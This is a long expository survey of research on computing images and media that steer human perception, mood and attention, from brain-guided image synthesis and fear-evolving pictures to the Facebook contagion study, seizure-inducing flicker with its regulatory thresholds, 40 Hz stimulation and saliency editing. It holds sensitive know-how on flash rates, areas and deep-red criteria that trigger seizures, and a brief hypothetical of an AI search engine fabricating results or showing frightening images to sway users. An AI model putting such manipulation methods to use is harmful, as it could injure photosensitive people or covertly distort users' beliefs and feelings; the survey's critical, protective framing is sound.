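Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. The paired choices in Veerabadran's experiments measure looking like, since people compared how cat-like two omelettes looked. The nine-way choice is closer to measuring appearing to be, but a person can pick "cat" as the best available description without believing that the picture shows a real cat. Researchers could separate the two by letting people answer "both" or "neither",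 rate their confidence and say whether someone had altered the picture.

Manipulation is a concern under either explanation. A viewer may read the altered picture correctly and still form a false belief about the scene in front of the camera. Someone who secretly alters a photograph that supposedly documents a real event deceives the viewer, just as a conventional forger would. But the two explanations call for different defences. If people are correctly seeing added features, comparing the picture with the original would expose the change, and a careful viewer might notice it unaided, whereas if the change exploits an error in human vision, looking harder might not help.

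### People who see different things

People differ in how they respond to ambiguous pictures, and a designer could try to exploit this. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits close to the boundary between two answers, such as a shape that one network classifies as 3 and another as 7. They collected 116,715 judgments of 19,943 such images from 246 people.

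Training networks on these judgments improved their predictions of people's answers by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 participants. The gain was largest for the most ambiguous images.

The team then tried to make two people give different answers to the same image. Eighteen new participants each judged about 500 digits, and the team tuned a network to each person. For every pair, they generated about 180 images that should look like one digit to the first person and another digit to the second.

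Tailoring the images to individuals raised the share that split a pair of people between the two intended digits by only about 3 percentage points compared with untailored images. Among the images that split a pair, the share in which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points.

The experiment is modest evidence that images can be targeted to individuals. A designer needs only a few hundred clicks per person, which are far easier to get than a brain scan. But the images were ambiguous by design and the paired test used only digits, so the experiment doesn't show that personal tuning can make someone misread a clear photograph.

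### Making pictures easier to learn from

The same technique can help people see what is in a picture. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a robust network to strengthen the correct category in a photograph instead of replacing it. When people saw animals for 17 milliseconds, their accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on versions enhanced with a budget of 20. Standard tools that adjust contrast and lighting made larger changes to the pictures but didn't significantly improve accuracy.

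Talbot and colleagues then used enhanced pictures to train beginners to recognize four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion or two kinds of colon tissue.

1. The robust network estimated how hard each picture would be for people, and the program started with the easier ones.
2. It enhanced the first block of pictures with a budget of 8, then halved the budget with each new block.
3. The last two of the eight training blocks contained ordinary, unenhanced pictures of every difficulty.
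4. Learners then took a test on new, unaltered pictures without being told whether they were right.

People trained this way scored an average of 60% on the moths, compared with 47% for a control group that saw random, unaltered pictures. They scored 47% on the skin lesions, compared with 38% for the control group. Chance was 25% in both tasks. The paper's headline gain of 33% to 72% compares how far each group scored above chance, which for the moths was 35 points with this training and 22 for the control group. Training also took 20% to 23% less time, although both groups saw the same number of pictures.

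These learners performed better on unaltered pictures, so the effect outlasted the enhanced images. However, the researchers tested them right after the training and didn't check how much they remembered days later.

Enhancement alone gave most of the benefit, with scores of 58% on the moths and 45% on the lesions. But choosing easier photographs and showing them in a shuffled order, without enhancement, gave the same scores. As with the images that Gu and colleagues chose for human brain regions, well-chosen existing photographs could match the computed ones.

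This kind of training can also mislead learners. Strong enhancement tended to turn harmless moles into similar smooth blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. The pictures came mostly from people with pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that the network might make every melanoma look more like a typical melanoma on pale skin. Doctors who learned from the enhanced pictures could become worse at recognizing the disease in patients with darker skin.

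## Optimized content and mood

Feelings are harder to measure than judgments about what a picture shows. When researchers alter a photograph of a dog so that people call it a cat, they can count how many people say "cat". But neuroscientists have no agreed way to read happiness or fear from a brain recording, so anyone optimizing a picture for a feeling has to use a substitute measure. Researchers have tried people's own ratings, EEG features, skin sweating and amygdala activity.

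All of these measures can change without the feeling changing. Even a rating, which comes closest to measuring the feeling, may reflect only that a person recognizes a picture as a happy one.

### Images aimed at the amygdala

Amygdala activity is hard to predict, although the amygdala's role in emotion makes it seem a natural target. In *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, two Emory University researchers fitted encoding models to fMRI scans of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer*. The models used a network trained to sort scenes into 20 emotional categories. Their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.046 with measured amygdala activity, compared with 0.217 in early visual cortex. A correlation of 0.046 corresponds to about 0.2% of the variation. Some of the rest comes from scanner noise and from the film's dialogue, music and plot,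 which the models ignored.

The researchers then ran the models on two standard collections of emotional photographs, which people had already rated for pleasantness and arousal (how intense the feeling is). Overall, the predicted amygdala response rose slightly with pleasantness and had no clear relation to arousal. Among the unpleasant pictures, however, the most unpleasant ones produced higher predictions. A picture designed to maximize this response could therefore be very pleasant or very unpleasant. The model of visual cortex tracked both pleasantness and arousal more closely than the amygdala model did, even though the amygdala is better known for its role in emotion.

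Next, the researchers synthesized images for the whole amygdala, for four of its parts and for two visual regions. For three of the four parts, the images raised the predicted response more than images made for other targets did. The team tested all of these images in computer simulations. The NeuroVolve experiment showed images designed for the amygdala to people in a scanner, and the measured activity changed as predicted. But this activity can accompany either pleasant or unpleasant feelings, so it is weak evidence of which one a viewer had. Jang, the Emory study's first author, has since written a dissertation on the subject, *An Exploration of Amygdala Function Using Sensory-Driven Optimized Images* (2026), but even its abstract is under embargo until May 2028.

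### How MindPilot works

*MindPilot*, which a team at the Southern University of Science and Technology in China released in February 2026, uses a viewer's EEG to guide a search for pictures that reproduce a target EEG response. The target is a list of numbers describing, for example, the response to a particular photograph.

1. The program shows a few candidate pictures and records the EEG response to each.
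2. A second program reduces each recording to features. These capture either what the picture seems to mean or how much power the signal has at different frequencies.
3. Each picture gets a score for how closely its features match the target.
4. The program fits a surrogate model, which predicts the score of a new picture from the scores so far. The slope of this model shows which way to change the pictures.
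5. A diffusion model draws new pictures in that direction. The program also blends the CLIP embeddings of two good candidates, keeps those two candidates and adds some fresh pictures, and the next round begins.

The search uses the surrogate's predictions in place of a gradient, which can't be computed through a living brain. Suppose pictures differed only in how much sky they contained. If a picture with 20% sky scored 0.50 and one with 30% scored 0.54, the surrogate might predict 0.58 for 40%, and the search would try that next. The real search handles 1,024 numbers per picture instead of one, and the scores are noisy.

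Most of the tests used an encoding model as a simulated viewer. In these tests, the average match to the target's features rose from 0.60 for random pictures to 0.74 in the first round and 0.85 in the best round. The simulator produced both the target and the responses, so these searches avoided most of the noise of real EEG. Picking the best round afterwards also inflates the 0.85 figure.

The gain was much smaller in a comparison with randomly chosen pictures. After ten rounds, pictures found with EEG guidance scored 0.546 for similarity to the target's EEG features, while the random pictures scored 0.524. A search that could use the target picture itself reached only 0.544, so the EEG score barely distinguishes a good match from a random picture. The guided pictures did resemble the target more in content, scoring 0.71 against 0.57 for the random ones.

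The team toned down its claims for this comparison when it revised the paper. One version introduced the comparison as a way "to conclusively demonstrate" that EEG feedback supplies essential information, while the revised text says only that it assesses what the feedback contributes. The revised appendix also says that a rival method, which reconstructs a picture directly from the target's EEG, isn't a strict upper limit on MindPilot's performance, although the main text still calls it one.

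### MindPilot's tests on people

Ten people, with an average age of 21, took part in two tasks. In the first, they memorized a picture for one minute and then viewed a series of others for five seconds each while 59 electrodes recorded their EEG. The EEG steered the search, and the participants rated how similar each picture was to the one they remembered. The researchers report that the ratings rose over ten rounds, but they describe the performance as moderate. They excluded four people from the analysis linking EEG scores to ratings because of poor recordings, and they had no documented cutoff for excluding a recording.

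The second task was about emotion, and the program used participants' ratings as its scores instead of EEG. Participants saw each picture for two seconds and rated how it made them feel, from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant). Over ten rounds, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60.

The emotion task produced the clearest change in feeling that *MindPilot* reports, and it needs no brain recording. The abstract mentions this task just before concluding that EEG-guided image synthesis is feasible, so a reader could easily assume that brain activity drove both tasks.

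The rise might not reflect a change in mood either. Suppose a person rates half the pictures in a collection 0.3 and the other half 0.6. A random selection averages 0.45. A program that learns to show only the second half raises the average to 0.60, although the person feels the same about every picture as before. The actual task began with 127 photographs, most of them from databases built to evoke particular emotions, so the program had a wide range to choose from. To show that optimization adds something, a study would have to find that the program's selection is rated higher than a set of pictures other people had already rated as pleasant, and it would have to ask participants about their general mood before and after.

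### Evolving frightening pictures

*Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience* (2024) included the kind of control that the MindPilot emotion task needed. Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel adapted the search that Ponce and colleagues had used on monkey neurons, and tried to make pictures that frighten people. The study is a proof of concept for a search guided by live fMRI, but it didn't use a scanner. The 20 participants rated their fear on a ten-point scale while a wearable sensor measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.

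Each search ran for ten generations of eight pictures. The pictures that supplied material for the next generation were chosen based on fear ratings in one condition, skin responses in another, and scores the computer assigned at random in the control condition.

The first searches didn't settle on any kind of content because the image generator, whose pictures depend on 768 numbers, could produce too wide a range of them. The researchers therefore analysed 2,700 pictures of animals and kept only the 80 directions of variation that best captured the differences between them. The search could then produce only animals, and it settled on a type within about six generations.

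In the last three generations, pictures evolved on fear ratings scored 1.67 points higher for fear than the control pictures. Pictures evolved on skin conductance scored 0.05 points lower than the controls, not a detectable difference. Both searches mostly produced insect-like creatures, while the controls tended towards mammals. The skin signal carried some information about feared animals, but not enough to make the pictures frightening. Valevicius and colleagues suggest that the body's response and conscious fear are partly independent. A noisy sensor and only eight pictures per generation could also explain the result.

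Only the fear ratings worked in this experiment, which is a meaningful obstacle to covert influence because people have to cooperate to give them. A wristband can record skin conductance without asking its wearer anything, but that measure did not work. The journal *Psychiatry and Clinical Neurosciences* has since published the research, as Skoltech announced in August in *Researchers developed a neural network-based approach for analyzing scary personal experiences* (2026).

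### A contest between a person and an image generator

Taschereau-Dumouchel also co-authored *Generative AI-based closed-loop fMRI system* (Kasahara, Oka and colleagues, 2024), which proposes putting fMRI into the loop with a design called DecNefGAN. The proposal is a plan for experiments and has no results yet.

A participant would first rate how strongly pictures evoke a chosen state, such as fear, and a program would learn which picture features go with high ratings. The participant would then lie in a scanner while a decoder learned to recognize the same state from brain activity. In the main experiment, an image generator would make pictures meant to strengthen that state and adjust them based on the decoder's output, while the participant tried to reach a different state. This would test how well people can resist and how the generator adapts when they do.

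Kasahara and colleagues imagine misuse in ordinary software, such as a search engine whose AI system fabricates results or shows images chosen to anger or frighten the user or to instil particular beliefs. They also warn that their own experiment could cause severe distress, because a generator rewarded for increasing fear would keep searching for whatever frightens the participant most.

Kasahara and colleagues point to decoded neurofeedback as a possible remedy. People earn a reward whenever their brain activity resembles a target pattern, without seeing the feared object or needing to know what the pattern represents. The team reports that this has reduced fear responses and shifted preferences for faces without participants' awareness. Unlike stimulus synthesis, it influences people through the reward rather than the picture on the screen. It raises the same concern about consent, which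 the team acknowledges when it mentions "mind control".

The search engine in their scenario could not run the decoder their method uses, because it has no scanner. It could run the first stage, which needs only a person's reactions to pictures. The studies by the MindPilot team and by Valevicius and colleagues suggest that this stage is enough to choose pictures that people rate as more pleasant or more frightening. The scanner would be more useful for finding out what those pictures do to the brain.

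Scanning time wouldn't rule the experiment out, since eighty pictures at ten seconds each take about 13 minutes. Decoding fear reliably from the response to a single picture is harder, and Kasahara and colleagues warn that decoding errors could send the search in unpredictable directions. The software is becoming easier to get. In *AutoNeuro*, Sherwood, Haydock and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source program that analyses fMRI data as the scanner produces it and uses the results to choose what happens next in the experiment.

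### Predicting the EEG response to emotional pictures

An encoding model would let a designer skip the live recordings. In *Concept2Brain*, Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) built one that predicts a person's average EEG response to a picture or text, and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on recordings from 88 people who looked at 360 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant photographs. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves*, reports that the viewers were university volunteers earning course credit.

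The most relevant part of the signal is the late positive potential, a rise in voltage over the back half of the head about 0.4 to 0.8 seconds after a picture appears. It is larger for emotional pictures than for neutral ones. Santos-Mayo and colleagues checked the model in several ways.

- On photographs held back from training, most correlations between predicted and measured EEG were above 0.6. Some of that agreement probably comes from the general response that almost any picture evokes. An erotic photograph scored −0.2, perhaps because safety filters had kept such content out of the network that interprets the pictures.
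- Across 1,078 other emotional photographs, the predicted late positive potential correlated with people's arousal ratings at 0.23. That is about 5% of the variation in the ratings, though the relation is only medium-sized in real EEG too.
- In a separate dataset of 40 people, the model closely matched the way the difference between responses to faces and cars varied across the scalp (a correlation of 0.91).
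- For a set of 420 fearful and neutral faces, it predicted stronger responses to the fearful ones, as earlier EEG experiments had found.
- It also produced responses that varied across pictures in step with fMRI and magnetic recordings of people looking at everyday objects, though these links were weaker.

All of these checks used pictures. The model also accepts text, because it takes its input through CLIP, but its training included no EEG from people reading. Santos-Mayo and colleagues advise extra caution with text, but they give an example in which 88 simulated people respond more strongly to a statement about the harms of climate change than to one about ways of limiting it. A campaign could already use the tool to compare slogans in this way, without knowing whether real readers would react as the simulated ones did.

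Using the model to increase a particular emotion would be difficult because pleasant and unpleasant pictures both enlarge the late positive potential. A search for the largest response would therefore favour emotional intensity, whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant. The amygdala models have much the same problem.

### Momentary feelings and lasting moods

An emotion is usually brief and about something, such as fear of the spider on the screen, while a mood lasts longer and needn't be about anything in particular. The experiments on optimized pictures measured emotion. Valevicius and colleagues asked about fear after each image, the MindPilot team asked after two seconds of viewing, and Concept2Brain predicts less than a second of emotional response. None of these measurements shows how a person feels an hour later.

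Psychologists have used films, stories and music to change moods in the laboratory for decades. Rainer Westermann and colleagues combined 250 effects in a 1996 meta-analysis, *Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures*. Films and stories worked best for both good and bad moods, especially when the experimenter told people to enter into the mood. For good moods, every other method, including music, was considerably weaker. Some of the measured change may come from people reporting what they think the experimenter wants, which is also a problem for the picture-rating studies.

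These moods also fade. In *Valence lasts longer than arousal* (2009), Patrick Gomez and colleagues found that the pleasant or unpleasant mood induced by film clips persisted into a later task, but the change in arousal did not. The mood persisted for minutes, which is longer than anything the optimized-image experiments tested. A fair test of a new method would therefore compare its pictures with a well-chosen film clip and keep asking people how they felt after each had ended.

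A picture's effect on mood also depends on what the viewer does with it. In *Visually grounded emotion regulation via diffusion models and user-driven reappraisal*, 20 people looked at negative photographs and in some trials reinterpreted them in a less upsetting way, sometimes with the help of AI-generated images. Reinterpretation moved the average rating from −1.07 to −0.18, close to neutral. The participants were trying to feel better, but someone who distrusted a frightening feed could presumably use the same technique to weaken its effect.

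### The Facebook experiment

In the best-known attempt to shift feelings outside the laboratory, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012 without telling them. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described the results in 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The system left out a share of friends' posts containing positive words for some users, and a share of those containing negative words for others. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users themselves wrote.

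People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and those who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words. The larger effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the group with fewer positive posts would use fewer positive words than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

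Kramer and colleagues argued that tiny effects matter at Facebook's size because they could add up to hundreds of thousands of altered emotional expressions a day. The experiment was also crude. It removed some existing posts based on the words in them, without designing new content or learning what affected each user. A system that did both might have a larger effect, and the 2012 data give no upper limit on its size.

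The researchers also did not ask anyone how they felt. Someone whose friends seem less cheerful than usual may write less cheerfully out of tact, without feeling any worse.

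## Flashing light, rhythmic sound and seizures

Optimized pictures have had small or brief effects on how people feel, but flashing light can cause an epileptic seizure in a small minority of people. This is the clearest case of media alone forcing a brain into an abnormal state, and it requires no encoding model or knowledge of the viewer. During the seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire together, and whoever made the images can't choose what the person thinks or feels.

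### How a picture triggers a seizure

*International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) describes two conditions for a seizure. The images must activate a large enough part of the visual cortex, and the neurons there must fire in sync. Large flashing areas activate more of the cortex than small ones, and regular flashes synchronize the neurons. In most people, other brain processes stop this synchrony from building up, but those processes may be impaired in photosensitive people.

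Strong activity in the visual cortex isn't enough by itself to provoke a seizure. Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022), in *Visually sensitive seizures*, note that some drifting stripes cause discomfort and a large cortical response without provoking seizures, presumably because they don't synchronize the neurons.

Most photosensitive patients react to light flashing 10 to 30 times per second, according to *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials*, and some react to anything from 2 to 60. High contrast makes flashes more dangerous. Stripes can also trigger seizures, even when they don't flash. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* puts the greatest risk at about three light–dark cycles per degree of vision, where one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

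Deep red can be dangerous even when the brightness hardly changes. The eye has three types of colour-sensitive cells, called cones. Jordan and Vanderheiden explain that most colours stimulate several types at once, and that signals from some cones inhibit the effects of others. Deep red light stimulates only the long-wavelength cones, so it escapes this inhibition. They also mention a competing explanation, that the danger depends on how much the two alternating colours differ. In a reanalysis of one experiment, that difference accounted for 75% of the variation in abnormal brain responses.

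The usual estimate is that 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, so a programme with ten million viewers would reach about 2,500 of them. An older estimate in *Seizure triggered by flicker electroretinogram in a patient* is 1 in 10,000 overall and 1 in 4,000 between the ages of 5 and 24. From 0.3% to 8% of the population show abnormal EEG activity when a doctor flashes a bright light at them, but most of these people never have a seizure. Photosensitive epilepsy is most common in older children and teenagers, and about twice as common in females as in males.

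### The Pokémon broadcast

On 16 December 1997, TV Tokyo broadcast an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which large areas of the screen alternated between red and blue 12 times a second. The brightness of the two colours differed only slightly. That evening, 685 children went to hospital.

This figure counts everyone doctors saw, though news reports often treat it as the number of seizures. *Challenges and New Directions in Augmented Reality, Computer Security, and Neuroscience* (2018) lists headache, nausea, blurred vision and general malaise as well as convulsions. It reports that hospitals admitted about a quarter of the children, roughly 170, but admission doesn't confirm a seizure.

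Jordan and Vanderheiden cite an official report that more than 10% of all viewers had symptoms such as headache or dizziness, and note that more people sought medical help after news programmes showed the clip again. Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew argued in *Pokémon Contagion* (2001) that a small number of real seizures, followed by alarming news coverage, set off a much larger wave of anxiety symptoms. This is plausible for many of the later and milder complaints. It doesn't explain the seizures, because researchers identified the sequence that caused them, and deep red flicker produces the same abnormal response in the laboratory.

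Jordan and Vanderheiden write that the broadcast drew attention to an unknown number of photosensitive people who have never had a seizure or a diagnosis. Warnings addressed to people with epilepsy would miss them, so the programme itself has to be safe.

### A limit that software can check

Britain already had rules on flashing images before the Pokémon broadcast, because a 1993 television advertisement for Pot Noodle had caused seizures in at least three people. After the broadcast, regulators extended the guidelines to cover red flashes. The main standards now treat a sequence as hazardous only if it exceeds three limits at once.

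- **Strength.** The brightness changes by at least 20 candelas per square metre, on a screen whose white is about 200, and the darker image is below 160. A change to or from deep red also counts.
- **Rate.** There are more than three flashes in any one second. One flash is a pair of opposite changes, such as dark to light and back.
- **Area.** The flashing covers more than a quarter of the screen.

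The Pokémon sequence changed by about 25 candelas per square metre, flashed at four times the permitted rate and filled large areas, so it would fail. Even a colour has a numerical test. Two of the standards count a colour as deep red if

R / (R + G + B) ≥ 0.8

where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue light, each from 0 to 1. A colour with values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 scores 0.86 and counts. Raising the green to 0.3 lowers the score to 0.72, so the colour no longer counts.

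Jordan and Vanderheiden describe a model of how well the limits protect people who would react to the most provocative flicker on a large television. The brightness limit alone would leave 7% of them at risk, the area limit alone 39%, and all the limits together 0.1%. The model multiplies the separate risks, so the rate limit alone must leave about 4% (0.07 × 0.39 × 0.04 ≈ 0.001). This multiplication is the model's weak point, because most experiments varied one property at a time and researchers know little about how the properties interact.

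A person may need an hour to check one minute of suspect footage frame by frame. Software has done the job since 2001, when the Harding Flash and Pattern Analyzer appeared, and broadcasters can now test a programme before it airs. Some hazardous material still gets through. Ofcom, the British regulator, found 30 broadcasts that broke its limits between 2005 and 2021, mostly after viewers complained.

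Complaints and cases fell in Britain and Japan, where regulators enforced rules on flashing images, but better screens probably explain part of the decline. Old televisions flickered 50 or 60 times a second regardless of what they showed, and at one time most European children with photosensitive epilepsy had their first seizure in front of one.

Regulators achieved this without fully understanding the biology. Fisher and colleagues write that the cellular and molecular mechanisms of photosensitivity remain largely unknown. The rules work because researchers know which measurable features of a video cause the harm, and roughly at what level. Nobody has comparable numbers for images meant to change a mood or a belief.

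The rules also cover only the media they name, so broadcast tests do not screen toys. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two girls, aged 9 and 10, who had prolonged absence seizures, in which awareness lapses, after looking at a popular toy pen with a flashing red light.

### Online and AI-generated video

The World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines apply similar limits to websites, but are stricter about area because people sit close to computers. A flashing patch must not fill more than a quarter of any circle 10 degrees wide in the viewer's field of view, even if it covers only a small part of the screen. American and European rules extend these limits to software and documents that governments buy or produce.

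Social media are harder to protect because anyone can post a video, and some people have done so to cause harm. Attackers put flashing animations on the Epilepsy Foundation's forums in 2008. In 2016, someone sent the journalist Kurt Eichenwald a flashing image with a threatening message, and he had a seizure. Looking away isn't a reliable defence because a person needs at least 0.16 seconds to react, and by then a 60-frame-per-second video has shown nine frames.

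Some companies now build protection into their products. TikTok screens uploads automatically and lets users skip flagged videos. In 2023, Apple added a setting that dims flashing lights in anything its devices display. Apple and the games company Electronic Arts also released free detection software that year, though neither program strictly follows any of the international standards.

Other tools try to repair the video. Kothari and Srivastava's *Flikcer* (2021) is a browser extension that finds harmful flashes and removes frames, with three settings that trade safety against how much of the original video is kept. Another team trained a neural network to turn hazardous videos into safer ones. The team trained it on ordinary videos with artificial flashing added, and didn't compare its output with the safety guidelines.

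Any of these tests can be run on AI-generated video, because they measure brightness, colour and timing in the frames, however the video was made. A broadcaster can check a finished film once, but a system that generates video live for each viewer has no finished film to check, a problem video games already have. Protection then has to come from the generator or the viewer's own device, as with Apple's dimming. *Visually-provoked seizures* (Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), the Epilepsy Foundation's latest expert consensus, advises designers of television, web videos and virtual reality to avoid bright flashing at 10 to 20 times a second.

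### The British offence

Britain has also made the attacks a crime. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the campaign for the law began when people flooded the Epilepsy Society's social media profile with flashing images while Zach, an eight-year-old boy with epilepsy, was raising money for the society. Zach was unharmed, but others reported seizures.

Section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 31 January 2024. It makes it an offence to send flashing images electronically with intent to harm someone with epilepsy, if the sender believes that such a person might see them or could reasonably foresee it. Showing someone the images on a device with the same intent is also an offence if the person showing them knows or suspects that the viewer has epilepsy. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Harm includes alarm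 and distress as well as seizures, so the offence doesn't require a seizure. The platform that carries the message doesn't count as the sender.

Section 183 covers malicious use of flashing images, so a careless animator commits no crime under it. The technical limits address accidental harm. The offence still depends on medical research, because the law defines flashing images as those that carry a risk of causing a seizure. An expert can measure a clip to help a court decide whether it carries that risk.

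### How brain rhythms follow a stimulus

Flicker affects the brain activity of people without epilepsy too. Each flash produces a small wave of voltage over the visual cortex. Ten flashes a second produce ten waves a second, so an EEG shows a peak at 10 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), often with smaller peaks at 20 and 30 Hz. Fisher and colleagues say that the brains of people without epilepsy follow flashes best at about 16 Hz, and emphasize that this response isn't a sign of disease. Regular clicks or pulses of sound have a similar effect on the auditory cortex.

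The peak may occur because the brain responds separately to each flash, or because one of its existing rhythms synchronizes with the flashes, which researchers call entrainment. An entrained rhythm should continue for a few cycles after the flashing stops.

Neither explanation gives a designer much control over thought. Some EEG rhythms accompany particular states. For example, activity at around 10 Hz tends to be strong when people relax with their eyes closed. But a light flashing ten times a second won't necessarily relax them, because the same activity can have more than one cause.

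### 40 Hz light and sound in Alzheimer's disease

The most ambitious attempt to get a lasting benefit from such rhythms is a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Hannah Iaccarino and colleagues at MIT reported in 2016 that light flickering at 40 Hz reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease, in the visual cortex of mice. Two MIT professors co-founded Cognito Therapeutics, which then developed goggles that deliver light and sound at 40 Hz. Medical Economics' *Cognito Therapeutics completes enrollment in landmark Alzheimer’s trial* reports that the treatment appeared to slow cognitive decline by 76% over six months in an earlier, smaller trial.

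The larger trial, HOPE, did not confirm this. Cognito announced in November 2026 that after 12 months the treatment had missed its primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance. *Kombinierte Licht- und Klangstimulation gegen Alzheimer verfehlt Studienziel* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026) reports no significant advantage over a sham treatment among 673 participants.

The company emphasizes a better result in people with mild disease. *Mild Alzheimer’s patients benefit from 40Hz sensory stimulation in national clinical trial*, from MIT's Picower Institute, where the research began, reports on 663 participants. The treatment slowed decline by 47% to 56% on three measures of cognition and daily functioning in the 395 people with mild Alzheimer's, but it didn't help the 268 with moderate disease.

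The researchers had planned to analyse the mild group separately, which makes the result more credible than if they had picked the group afterwards. But they used several measures, some of which showed no significant benefit even in this group, and independent experts were cautious. The percentages may also make the differences sound larger than they are. If untreated patients lost 5 points on a scale, a 56% slower decline would mean losing 2.2 points.

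The benefits looked even greater, at up to 82%, among the 169 people with mild disease who used the goggles at least 70% of the intended time. That comparison is weaker because people who keep up a daily treatment for a year may be healthier or have more help at home. Cognito plans to seek US Food and Drug Administration approval for the goggles. Even if the goggles work, they would slow a disease over many months of daily use, which is very different from putting an idea into someone's head.

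### Binaural beats

Binaural beats are a popular audio product, sold with promises of relaxation or better concentration. A listener wearing headphones hears a steady tone in each ear, at slightly different pitches. With 400 Hz in the left ear and 410 Hz in the right, many people hear a single tone that pulses ten times a second:

beat rate = |410 − 400| = 10 Hz

The brain creates the beat when it combines the signals from the two ears, neither of which receives a pulsing sound. If a loudspeaker plays both tones together, they mix in the air and the sound itself pulses. Researchers call these monaural beats, and they make a useful comparison.

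Some controlled trials of binaural beats have found benefits. In 2005, Padmanabhan and colleagues studied 108 patients waiting for surgery. Anxiety scores fell by 26% in those who heard a soundtrack with binaural beats, 11% in those who heard the same soundtrack without them and 4% in those who heard nothing. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies of memory, attention, anxiety and pain, Garcia-Argibay and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.45 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen listener would do better than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 62% of the time. The true benefit may be smaller, because small studies are more likely to be published when they find one.

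In a much larger experiment, by contrast, binaural beats worsened mental performance. For *Reverse effect of home-use binaural beats brain stimulation* (2023), Klichowski and colleagues gave 1,000 people a two-part intelligence test at home. Those who listened to the beats during the second part did worse, although the researchers had told some of them that the sounds would help. Silence and other sounds made no difference.

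It is also unclear whether changes in brain rhythms explain any of the benefits. In 2023, Ingendoh and colleagues reviewed 14 EEG studies. Five supported the idea that brain rhythms follow binaural beats, eight contradicted it and one had mixed results.

Orozco Perez, Dumas and Lehmann measured brain rhythms and mood in *Binaural Beats through the Auditory Pathway* (2020). Activity in the cortex followed both binaural and monaural beats, but monaural beats more strongly. Neither changed listeners' reported mood.

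## Optimized content and attention

Companies that sell advertising or subscriptions have a strong reason to optimize media for attention, and they can measure it from behavior without recording brain activity. But "attention" can mean where people look, what they remember or how long they stay, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, viewers may look at a logo without remembering it, or fall asleep while a television series keeps playing.

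### Guiding the eyes

A salience model, trained on eye-tracking recordings, predicts where people will look in a picture by giving each pixel a score from 0 to 1. In *Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction* (2021), Aberman, He and colleagues used such a model to edit photographs so that distracting objects, such as a bright sign behind the main subject, would attract less attention.

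The user marks the distracting region, and the program searches for the edit with the lowest value of

loss = (salience inside the region)² + β · (change outside the region)²

Both squares are summed over pixels, and β sets how strongly the program protects the rest of the picture. For example, if a region is one pixel with a salience of 0.8, lowering its salience to 0.3 cuts the first term from 0.64 to 0.09. That edit is worth making if it adds less than 0.55 to the second term. When the goal is to attract the eye instead, the target is a salience of 1 inside the region.

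When Aberman and colleagues let the program add noise freely, the model's predicted salience fell, but the objects still stood out. They therefore allowed only four kinds of edits: recolouring the object, stretching nearby background over it, blending it into its surroundings with a small network, or replacing it with something plausible from an image generator.

Twenty people then looked at 31 pictures for five seconds each while a phone's front camera tracked their eyes. Each person saw either the original or the edited version of each picture. Gaze on the marked region fell by 93% with stretching, 53% with blending, 43% with recolouring and 35% with the image generator. The drop from stretching is the least surprising, since stretching often removes the object altogether.

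The exact sizes of the reductions are uncertain because the paper reports the first three percentages twice, once for viewers' gaze and once for predicted salience. The measured and predicted reductions are unlikely to match to a tenth of a percentage point in all three cases, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The significance tests on the gaze data still support a real reduction.

Subtler edits seem to have weaker effects. *Look here! A parametric learning based approach to redirect visual attention* (2020) describes small adjustments that keep a photograph realistic. Aberman and colleagues found that this method reduced predicted salience by 26%, less than any of the three stronger edits they compared it with.

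Newer programs build the intended focus into a picture from the start. *GazeFusion* (2024) describes an image generator that takes a map of where viewers should look. Eye tracking of 20 people showed that its pictures directed their gaze to the intended places better than pictures from two other methods. In *Amplify What You Gaze At* (2026), 26 people compared pictures from a newer method with those from the strongest competing method. The newer method received 68.8% of the votes for better emphasizing the intended object, but the votes reflect viewers' opinions, not measurements of where they looked.

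People can look at something without noticing what matters about it. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) tracked 59 people's gaze by webcam while they judged whether AI had altered a picture. It treats drawing the eye to an edit and recognizing the edit as separate stages.

### Making pictures and videos memorable

People tend to remember the same pictures as one another, so a network can learn to predict which ones they will remember. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, used a predictor called MemNet to steer an image generator. The program changes z, the list of numbers behind each picture:

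new z = z + α · θ

Here θ is a direction that raises predicted memorability, and α controls the strength of the change. A positive α should make the picture more memorable and a negative α less so. Increasing α usually made the main object larger, brighter and more central, and often simplified the background.

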